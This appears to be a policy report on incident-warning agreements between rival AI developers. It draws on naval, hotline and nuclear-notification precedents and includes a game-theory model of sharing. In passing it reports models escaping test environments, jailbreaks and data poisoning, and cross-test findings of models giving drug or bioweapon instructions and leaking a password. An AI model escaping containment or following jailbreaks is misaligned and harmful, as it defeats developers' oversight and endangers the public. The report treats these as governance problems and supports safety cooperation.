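Redden and Saunders' explanation fits the record best. It explains why adding rules in 2014 and 2015 made little difference, and why behaviour improved once China's leaders wanted better relations. Publicity and weak signatures probably made matters worse, but fixing them would not have removed China's reason for taking risks.

### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963. It was a teletype link rather than a telephone, which gave each side time to translate a message and think about the reply. They updated it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

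The Washington–Moscow hotline proved useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, a US surveillance ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flight for US intervention in the war. The message was short and revealed almost nothing that Soviet forces in the area could not see for themselves.

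The US–China lines have a much worse record. The two countries established a presidential hotline in 1998, but according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the EP-3 collision in 2001. This counts against Winkler's hope for higher-level agreements, since the hotline already had the most senior backing possible.

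A Defense Telephone Link between the two ministries followed in 2008. Either side must normally request a call 48 hours ahead. The agreement exempts emergencies, but the other side still has to accept the call. Karson and Koh report that China left the line dormant during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after the discovery of a Chinese balloon over the United States in 2023. One reason, according to Alberque and colleagues, is that the Communist Party wants political control over any direct communication with the United States. Needing permission also keeps officers from answering quickly.

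The line has had some successes. Senior officers used it in 2018, and in 2019 China initiated a call for the first time, eleven years after the agreement. The two countries are still trying to improve on it. The journal The Watch reports that their defence ministers agreed in November 2025 to set up further military channels. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September 2026 summit produced a promise of faster work on military crisis communications, as well as the plan for an AI incident channel.

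A hotline makes it possible to send a warning quickly, but the side that caused the problem may not send one. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. The two armies had had a hotline since 1971, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate. India may have been embarrassed, or unsure what had happened, and an AI developer whose model had escaped could hesitate for the same reasons. An agreement can make the decision to send a warning easier by requiring a first message before all the facts are known.

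### Launch notices and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The most durable example is a system for exchanging messages that are almost always routine. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, with translators and experts to exchange the notifications that their agreements required. In May 1988 they also agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, so that neither side would mistake a test for an attack.

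The 1988 agreement has only six short articles. Before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, a party must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay does not require another message. The agreement does not require parties to disclose the missile's type or performance. Later treaties did, but the requirement to share performance data lapsed in 2009.

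Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since the agreement took effect. Russia says it kept sending notices after February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. It also notified the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. Neither side has accused the other of failing to give notice since New START expired in February 2026. Most information on compliance is confidential, so the main evidence is the absence of complaints. This is fairly good evidence, because if one government missed a notice, the other would probably complain.

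Both countries have unusually strong incentives to give notice of missile tests. Each has satellites and radars that can detect a large missile within minutes, so concealing a test would gain little and might cause a nuclear alert. The notice reveals almost nothing that those sensors wouldn't pick up anyway. Because both countries test missiles, staff on each side also get regular practice at sending and receiving notices.

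Practice at the centres is not enough if messages don't reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a US missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

More ambitious plans failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to create a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work around the clock and share early-warning data. A companion agreement extended notices to shorter-range missiles and space launches. Talks on carrying out both agreements stalled over money, liability, taxes and, above all, US missile defence. The 1988 agreement continued unchanged. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last longer than broad and intrusive ones.

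Agreements among many countries can also suffer when one member thinks another is not complying. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 asks its members to announce missile and space launches. Russia began sending these notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, partly, it said, because the United States was not complying. The United States began sending its own in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume.

China has had a launch notice agreement with Russia since 2009 but has long avoided one with the United States, perhaps because it fears that US intelligence would learn from the notices when and where to watch. It did warn the United States and several other countries before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin announced agreements on nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic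 meeting in China* (2026), so China's position may be changing.

### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

Unlike missile tests, most AI incidents would be unplanned, so the closer comparison is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months later, through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

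The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, of what happened, when and where. It must follow up with details that help others protect their people, such as the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather and the measures it has taken. Each state names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one open at all hours. The notifying state can mark information as confidential.

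Two features are useful for a drafter. First, the duty to send an initial notice is separate from the duty to supply details, so a government must send the notice even if its investigation is incomplete. Second, the details concern the hazard to others, so a government can describe a radioactive cloud without publishing the reactor's design.

The convention does not require states to report a near miss that stays inside the plant, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. It also does not provide for inspections or penalties. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, but no government reported an accident. Scientists later traced the probable source to the southern Urals, and Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so it is debatable whether the convention required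 a notice. But the episode suggests that a state may stay silent about a release its neighbours can detect if they cannot prove where it came from.

### Conditions for success

These cases are few, and almost all are between governments, so any general conclusions are tentative. The first condition below has the strongest support, because the US–China rules lacked it and failed, even though they resembled INCSEA in most other ways.

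- Both sides want to prevent the event itself. Rules of conduct do little if one side benefits from the danger.
- They agree on where the rules apply and who must follow them. The US–China rules have been weakest in disputed waters and among civilian vessels.
- A party that hides an event runs a real risk of discovery, and the others can tell who was responsible.
- The required message is narrow and reveals little that a rival could exploit. Launch notices meet this condition, whereas the plan to share early-warning data did not.
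- The people at each end exchange routine messages, can answer an urgent one without political approval, and can get it to whoever needs to act.
- Both sides expect to lose something if the channel closes, so neither can use a suspension as a cheap way to punish the other.

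## Do rival AI developers meet the conditions for such an agreement?

Most proposals to copy INCSEA for AI concern military machines that might collide, rather than companies that train models. The naval analogy fits drones much better than it fits developers, so these proposals give only limited support to an agreement between developers.

### The proposals from 2021 to 2024

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It would cover military systems that act without direct human control, especially in the air and at sea. Governments would agree on how these systems should behave when they meet. They might also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up military consultations, possibly with a hotline.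 The agreement would not have to be legally binding. Its purpose would be to make the systems more predictable and to help each side judge whether a human commander had intended a system's actions.

Horowitz and Scharre point out that navies have dealt with a similar problem. Warships and privateers once operated largely on their own at sea, so European states developed prize law, rules on which ships these vessels could attack and how they had to treat the crews. Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, makes a similar proposal and stresses that governments have no established procedure for the aftermath of an accident involving an autonomous system. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still describes an agreement about military systems, which could build on the existing US–China talks on maritime incidents.

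The 2023 workshop that OpenAI held with Berkeley extended the idea to AI companies. Shoker and colleagues cite the 2021 proposal but write about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train. Participants suggested a database of international security incidents that these models cause, perhaps focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviours. Hotlines would help governments establish who or what was responsible for an apparently hostile act. Participants did not settle why a company would take part, or how others could rely on its reports without seeing its intellectual property.

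CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) proposes that the United States and China extend their existing rules of behaviour to uncrewed ships and aircraft, agree on standard signals, and keep nuclear weapons off these systems. The two countries would also define zones that armed uncrewed systems must stay out of, and create a way to announce that a machine is out of control. A March 2023 incident shows why the existing rules need updating. A Russian fighter dumped fuel near a US drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) states that the fighter's actions would have violated INCSEA if the drone had had a crew.

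CNAS's 2024 report also includes a tabletop exercise, in which participants acted out a hypothetical crisis with the proposed measures in place. The report concludes that one or both sides might set the measures aside in a full-blown crisis. A government can lose a drone without anyone dying, so both sides may want to use drones to pressure each other without starting a war.

That reason does not apply to AI companies, but the general problem probably does. A developer is most likely to abandon an agreement when it thinks a rival is about to take a decisive lead, which is also when it is most tempted to cut back on safety testing. INCSEA held up during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, so such agreements can survive a crisis. Still, it would be unwise to rely on one to work for the first time in an emergency.

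### Fear of the same accident

A collision at sea could kill sailors on both ships, which gave both captains a reason to avoid it. The AI equivalent would be an accident that hurts every developer or every government, whoever causes it.

Some evidence suggests that rivals see common hazards. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. They would have had little reason to sign it if they thought flaws in one company's models were irrelevant to their own. As for governments, Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that both the United States and China worry about the role of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

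A near miss in the spring of 2026 shows how a chatbot's error might lead to a confrontation that neither the US nor China would want. CNN reported it in September, and Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the planned US–China channel, retells it. A US military analyst used an AI chatbot to help assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

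Sceptics can reply that fear of an accident is weaker than fear of losing. Lonergan quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and adds that China also sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the party, a concern the United States hardly shares. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, writes that the two countries cannot yet agree on AI's most serious risks. Cyberspace is a discouraging precedent. In its 2021 report, CNAS attributes the difficulty of agreeing on rules there partly to the lack of clearly shared interests.

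An incidents agreement requires only that the parties agree on a short list of events that both would want to hear about, even if they rank the risks differently. Any party would probably include a model that has escaped its developer's control and is attacking foreign infrastructure.

The premise that rivals share a fear of accidents is weaker for companies, because one company's accident can help another's business. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) note in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* that a firm may keep a defence against cyberattacks to itself because an attack on a competitor could bring it new customers. An ordinary data leak at an AI company could likewise benefit its rivals, but a catastrophe that led governments to restrict all frontier training would hurt every developer. Developers therefore probably share a fear of severe accidents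 but not of minor ones, which is a reason to start with a narrow agreement.

### Seeing a breach

INCSEA worked without inspectors because a dangerous manoeuvre usually had witnesses on both sides. This partly applies to military AI. CNAS's 2021 report notes that outsiders can see what a drone does even though they cannot inspect its code. According to CNAS's 2024 report, a rival can check a drone's position, speed, markings and signals, and sometimes whether it is armed, but cannot readily tell whether a human is steering, how the drone will respond to an attack, or which state controls it.

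Almost everything in an agreement between developers would be similarly hard to check. A rival cannot see whether a test environment was sealed or whether a model tried to leave it, let alone whether managers decided to keep quiet about it. Even the victims may not notice a break-in, as Anthropic's incidents showed.

Events inside a laboratory can still become known, because employees talk and change jobs, and outside researchers find flaws on their own. A developer that discovers a weakness in its own model may also suspect that a rival with a similar model found the same weakness months ago and said nothing.

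Technical methods might help verify some promises. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests researching how third parties could verify that a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are protected, without gaining access to them. The paper cites nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent. Such a method would confirm that a safeguard exists, but not that a company had reported everything it should.

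This premise therefore mostly fails, which is the most important difference from the naval case. An agreement may still be possible. Naghizadeh and Liu accept that monitoring will always be imperfect when the information is private, but show that it can be enough if firms are sufficiently patient.

### Equality and a shared professional code

Rough equality between the two navies helped in 1972 because each could respond to harassment in kind. CNAS's 2024 report lists unequal capabilities among the common obstacles to negotiating confidence-building measures, and notes that China tends to see verification as favoring the stronger side.

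The best American and Chinese models are close by at least one public measure. Huxiu cites figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a leaderboard on which users choose the better of two answers. The leading US model scored 1,503 and the leading Chinese model 1,464, so the US model would win about 55% of direct comparisons. These scores are weak evidence of which country's laboratories are first to encounter dangerous capabilities, because they measure which answers people prefer and cover only released models. One of the models in OpenAI's July 2026 incident was unreleased.

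Inequality between companies also means that those behind gain more from sharing warnings than the leader does. The leader will tend to find new hazards first, so it will send more warnings than it receives, and its rivals may learn something from each one about where the technology is going. The leader might still accept, because it would have much to lose if a weaker company's accident led to new restrictions on everyone. It may also expect to fall behind at some point, when it would want to receive warnings itself.

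The navies' other advantage was a common professional code, since their officers already followed the international collision regulations. CNAS's 2024 report concludes that the measures most likely to succeed build on existing rules. AI developers have fewer rules to build on. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the industry lacks a standard way to report security failures involving AI agents and learn from them. More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, have backed a proposal to create one.

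Still, developers already have some relevant practices to build on. According to Shoker and colleagues, commercial laboratories are often willing to publish their safety research, and the colleagues' report itself has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Software security also has an established practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes how Anthropic followed this practice in April 2026 after its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview found serious flaws in widely used software. Engineers who already handle software flaws this way could learn to handle flaws in models similarly.

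It is less clear that this code extends to US–China relations. After the Chinese military refused a hotline call during the 2023 balloon crisis, one researcher suggested that officers in the Chinese system try above all to avoid blame. An engineer or official who thinks that way will be slow to pass on bad news, even if the agreement requires it.

### Gains from breaking the rules

Ideally, a rule would be self-enforcing, meaning that breaking it would hurt whoever did so. CNAS's 2021 report gives the example of the ban on refusing to take prisoners. An army that breaks it gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. The report contrasts this with prize law in the First World War. Submarines had to surface to follow the rules, which exposed them to attack. This gave them such a strong incentive to ignore the rules that the result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

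Some rules of conduct for AI developers are nearly self-enforcing. Checking that a test environment has no route to the internet takes little effort, and a company that skips the check may have to explain a break-in. A duty to warn is more like the submarine rule, because obeying it can expose the sender.

Ding gives two examples from 2026. Anthropic's April announcement alerted software companies to flaws they had to fix, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model able to find them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme that gives trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. Public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. The second example is clearer, although it did not involve a safety warning. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes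 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Ding also builds a mathematical model of the problem, in which a laboratory with verified evidence of a hazard must decide whether to publish a warning. Its rival cannot see how advanced the laboratory is, but knows that advanced projects turn up dangerous findings more often. A warning confirms the hazard, which makes rushing ahead look more dangerous, but it also suggests that the sender has made progress, which makes catching up more valuable. If the second effect is strong enough, the rival will speed up at least some of the time.

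Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so in the model they withhold warnings more often than others. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but in a wide range of cases it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel can reduce how much the rival speeds up in response to each public warning.

A more encouraging result is that voluntary warnings can lower the expected accident risk even if they cause the rival to speed up. This holds when the laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it, because it would not otherwise accept the disadvantage of a faster rival. It may not hold when the laboratory has another reason to report, such as a subsidy, so a drafter should be cautious about rewarding companies for the number of warnings they send.

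The model is theoretical and covers a single decision to warn, so it leaves out the possibility that a developer might warn a rival today, to its own disadvantage, in the hope of being warned later. Its willingness to do so depends on whether it expects the rivalry to last.

### A rivalry that may not last

The US and Soviet navies had good reason to expect to keep meeting for decades. An officer who hid something at one annual review would face the same navy at the next and still need its cooperation. AI developers may not expect to deal with each other for that long. Some may think the first company to automate AI research will get so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter.

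A developer decides whether to share based on what it expects, so a belief that the race will end early could undermine an agreement even if that belief is wrong and several strong companies keep competing for many years. *To regulate or not* (2019), a game-theory study of AI races, similarly distinguishes races that end after a few rounds of development from those that last for many.

### A model of when sharing pays

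The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. Two developers have agreed to warn each other of hazards. In each period, say three months, each has probability *q* of finding something it should report. Sending a warning leaves the sender worse off by *c* and the receiver better off by *b*. Each developer values a benefit in the next period at *d* times the same benefit now, where *d* is between 0 and 1. If one withholds a warning, the other finds out with probability *p* and, if it does, never shares again.

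A developer that withholds a warning saves *c* immediately but puts the rest of the agreement at risk. In an average period the agreement brings it *q* × *b* in warnings received and costs it *q* × *c* in warnings sent, for a net value of *q*(*b* − *c*). To get the value of all future periods, multiply this by *d*/(1 − *d*), which is the sum of *d*, *d*², *d*³ and so on. A developer that withholds a warning loses that total with probability *p*, so it will share if

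*c* ≤ *p* · [*d*/(1 − *d*)] · *q* · (*b* − *c*).

Suppose *c* = 1, *b* = 10 and *q* = 0.2. The agreement is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 per period. If *d* = 0.95, its future periods are worth a total of 19 × 1.8 = 34.2, and a 3% chance of detection is enough to make sharing worthwhile. The table shows how this changes when the developers care less about the future or lose more by sharing a warning.

| Weight on the next period (*d*) | Value of the future, in periods | Detection needed if a warning costs 1 | Detection needed if a warning costs 3 |
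|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 3% | 11% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 14% | 54% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 56% | No rate is enough |

One can interpret *d* as the probability that the race continues for another period. At 0.95, a developer expects 19 more periods on average, or nearly five years. At 0.5, it expects only one more. If giving a warning lowers its payoff by 3, the agreement's future value to it is then only 1.4, so it would withhold the warning even if it were certain of being caught.

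A known end date would be even worse, because neither developer would have a reason to share in the final period, when there would be no future cooperation to lose. Both would foresee this, so they would have no reason to share in the period before either, and so on back to the start. Real races do not have a known final date, but by the same reasoning, sharing could decline as developers come to believe the end is near, even if the agreement does not change.

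If developers do expect a short race, the best time to start sharing is now, when they have the most to gain from future warnings. The agreement should begin with warnings that do the sender little harm. Drafters can do little about *d*, but they can lower *c* by asking for less sensitive detail and raise *p* through better monitoring. They can also raise *q* by including near misses, although a warning about a near miss may help its receiver less.

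It is unknown how close developers are to any row of the table. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies a similar repeated game to AI governance but does not measure the discount factor or the chance of detection. It hypothesises that cooperation will be hard to sustain without an authority, reliable monitoring or credible commitments.

### What the model omits

In the model, one detected breach ends the agreement forever, which is harsher than anything INCSEA's parties did. Soviet warships deliberately bumped US ships in 1988, and the reviews continued. If the punishment for withholding is instead a one-year suspension (four periods), the necessary detection rate rises from 3% to about 16%, with *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.95. For a one-period suspension, it is about 58%. A more forgiving agreement therefore needs better monitoring. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could cause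 an unforgiving agreement to collapse. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that firms could do without a central monitor if they had a platform for reporting whether they believed others were keeping to the agreement.

The model also treats the two developers as equals. Suppose instead the leader finds a reportable hazard with probability 0.3 per period and the other developer with probability 0.1. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 10, the agreement is worth 0.7 per period to the leader and 2.9 to the other developer. If *d* = 0.5, the leader will not share at any detection rate, while the other developer would share at about 34%. A developer that is ahead and expects to win soon is therefore the hardest to keep in an agreement, and its rivals may most need its warnings.

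Some warnings also do far more harm than others to the developer that sends them. If the agreement is worth 1.8 per period, *d* = 0.95 and the chance of detection is 10%, a developer would send any warning that does it up to about 3.4 in harm. It would withhold a more damaging one, such as a finding that reveals what its next model can do. Developers could therefore share routine reports reliably under an agreement and still withhold the most important warning.

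Adding more companies could make sharing easier. In Naghizadeh and Liu's simplest example, each firm loses a fixed amount by disclosing and gains a fixed amount from every other firm that discloses. With six firms, all are better off sharing if the gain from each of the others is more than a fifth of the loss. But warning five rivals may also hurt a firm more than warning one. *Conversations among Competitors* (Stein, 2008) presents a theoretical model in which competitors' more valuable ideas tend to stay within small groups, while less developed ideas travel further. The same might be true of warnings, with general alerts going to the whole industry and detailed findings to one or two trusted rivals.

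Finally, the model leaves out the harm that a rival's accident can do to the sender. If warning a rival saves the sender *s* by making such an accident less likely, the net cost of the warning is *c* − *s*. A warning that costs 3 but saves its sender 2 has a net cost of 1, so a detection rate of 56% would be enough even at *d* = 0.5. If *s* is greater than *c*, the developer has reason to send the warning without any agreement. This is most likely for hazards that could lead to a catastrophe or industry-wide restrictions, and least likely when a developer expects the damage to stay with its rival.

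## Setting up a channel between companies

Rival AI developers already have one channel for warning each other, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure ways of sharing safety information among companies, governments and others. It then worked with its members' experts and lawyers to settle the terms of their March 2025 agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

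- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attack and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

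Most of this would count as dangerous findings. An escape from a test environment might fit the third category, but members do not have to send a message after any particular event.

Anyone setting up or revising a channel has to decide who belongs to it, how members send messages, whether sharing is voluntary, and who may see which information.

### Who belongs

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A small group of similar companies has some advantages. A flaw in one member's model is likely to matter to the others, and their engineers can understand it with little explanation. Each member has secrets to protect, so it has reason to handle the others' secrets carefully.

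The disadvantage is that many developers do not receive the shared information. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, nor any startup is a member. The Forum announced in February 2026 that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but in May it still described expansion as future work. Musk's company does join some industry pledges. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists it, as xAI, among six companies that signed a voluntary plan in September 2026, though that plan centres on internal controls and audits.

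The July 2026 incidents involved Hugging Face and one of Anthropic's testing partners, which suggests that a channel should include some companies that do not train frontier models. Hosting platforms and testing contractors could have limited membership, exchanging alerts without seeing details of unreleased models.

No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum either. Chris Meserole, its executive director, has testified that foreign models now match American capabilities within four to six months. A prompt American warning would therefore often reach a Chinese laboratory before it had built a model with the same hazard. But several members accuse Chinese laboratories of copying their models, and are unlikely to admit those laboratories to a group that discusses how to prevent it. A separate, narrower arrangement seems more realistic. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong,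 proposed an international incident-reporting pilot so that lessons would not stay within one company or country, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Chinese companies might find such a pilot easier to join than an American industry body.

The draft SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange) scheme would be much broader than the Forum. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that it would treat open and proprietary systems alike. If all of its 120 or more backers joined, members would learn about more incidents, but a developer would be unlikely to describe a dangerous new capability to such a large group. SAFE is therefore better suited to sharing general lessons, and the Forum to sharing sensitive details.

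### Directly or through an intermediary

In a direct channel, an engineer who finds a hazard contacts a counterpart at the rival company. This is the fastest route, and the recipient can ask questions. Direct channels become unwieldy in a large group, because six companies need only 15 pairs of contacts but 120 would need 7,140. Company lawyers may also object, since Just Security reports that antitrust law is too unclear for them to let researchers approach competitors freely.

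An intermediary can hide the sender's identity, which may make companies more willing to report embarrassing failures. It can also notice when several companies report the same minor problem. But it adds delay, and it needs staff who understand a report well enough to know what they can safely remove. Its records would also be a tempting target for hackers, since they would describe every member's weaknesses.

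Companies are more willing to share secrets in a small group, but anonymity is hard to provide there. If one of the Forum's six members sends an anonymous warning, each recipient knows that it came from one of the other five, and a few technical details may be enough to identify the sender.

The Forum combines the two approaches, since it supplies the legal and technical system for sharing and has put researchers at different companies in touch. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those that banking and other industries use to exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

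An agreement should probably let companies notify each other either directly or through an intermediary, as the 1986 nuclear accident convention lets states do. If a model gets loose on the internet, its developer needs to message the other companies directly within hours, but a report on a near miss can wait for an intermediary to edit it.

### Voluntary or binding

Sharing under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary. The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better than legal duties do. A duty broad enough to cover every near miss could produce so many reports that the serious ones would be hard to find.

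This conclusion is convenient for the Forum's members, who would have to write the reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that governments require reports of near misses and ensure lessons reach the whole industry. It notes that OpenAI told the European Union's authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but that EU rules do not require developers to routinely share such lessons with each other.

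Voluntary promises also tend to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores Google DeepMind's safety framework 50% for information sharing because of wording such as "may" and "aim to". The company aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, but it only "may also consider" telling other organisations, so it could keep its promise without ever warning a rival.

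A contract could bind companies to send a short notice of a few severe events and leave everything else, including the technical details, to their judgement. Developers have more reason to withhold warnings that hurt them, so a duty would be most useful for those. Companies would also try hardest to avoid sending these warnings, so the contract would need some penalty for silence.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might eventually require a channel between companies. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the companies are copying FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for reporting safety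 incidents, but its enforcement powers were still unclear.

Its membership was also undecided. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same report, 李 adds that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that the body could become a barrier to such competitors. A body with stronger rules might therefore have fewer members than the Forum already has.

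### Who may see what

The Forum connects teams working on defences against a particular risk. Recipients may use what they learn for nine listed purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and fixing flaws in their own systems. All nine concern safety or security, so a company may not use a rival's findings to build a better product.

Such a rule is hard to enforce, because nobody outside a company can see why its engineers chose one experiment over another. It also cannot stop managers from concluding that a rival has pulled ahead, which they can do without misusing the technical details. In Ding's model, this reaction leads advanced laboratories to withhold warnings.

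Limiting who receives the details may work better than limiting what recipients do with them. In a tiered scheme, every member might receive a brief alert, and only those with affected models would receive technical information. Only the intermediary would keep the full records. This would also make leaks less likely, which matters because a collection of working jailbreaks is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

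However, a sender may not know whose models are affected, and a company that sees only the short alert may not realise that it should ask for more. According to the Forum's brief, companies may also receive so many low-value messages that they stop reading them, or an important message may reach nobody who can act on it because no one is assigned to receive it. Each company should therefore name, for each type of hazard, a person with the authority to request details and order a search of its logs.

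### How much companies have used the Forum's channel

Nearly all the public evidence comes from the Forum itself. Its 2025 announcement mentions two early cases in which the Forum alerted researchers at other firms, one to jailbreaks Anthropic had found and the other to OpenAI's threat reports. Both cases concerned material that the companies published. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) assesses a 2023 promise by developers to work towards sharing information about risks. It counts only information that goes beyond public disclosure, so these two cases would probably not qualify.

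Later statements describe more substantial sharing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have harmless or dangerous uses. In May the Forum said that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

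The Forum has not published how many messages members have sent, which flaws they have fixed or how quickly they fixed them. Most of its examples are vulnerabilities and defences. It is therefore unclear whether members share much about capabilities of concern, the findings most likely to give away a secret.

The events of July 2026 are a better test, and the result is discouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic had both belonged to the agreement for more than a year, yet Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI may have needed time to establish that its models were responsible, and it may have sent a private warning that neither company has mentioned. But nothing in the public record suggests that a warning reached Anthropic through the Forum's channel before the announcement. The companies also had plenty to share, since every major AI laboratory had reported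 cyber incidents by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with each other directly. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models did best at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. In one case, Opus 4's reasoning identified an attempt to extract a password and concluded that it should return nothing, but its answer revealed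 the password.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs or biological weapons. The exercise shows that close competitors can exchange dangerous findings like these and even publish them. OpenAI also learned that errors by its automatic grader had made the Claude models look worse in one jailbreak test.

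The companies did not include unreleased models in the tests. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have feared antitrust scrutiny, though ordinary secrecy could also explain it. Leaving these models out is a serious limit because one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. Access was also fragile, as Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the tests in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Both companies described the dispute as unrelated to the tests.

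Regular cross-testing could partly make up for the lack of outside witnesses in AI laboratories. A developer that expects a rival to test its model has less reason to hide a flaw the rival may find anyway. But cross-testing would not reveal an escape during an internal test, because the escape leaves no trace in the released model.

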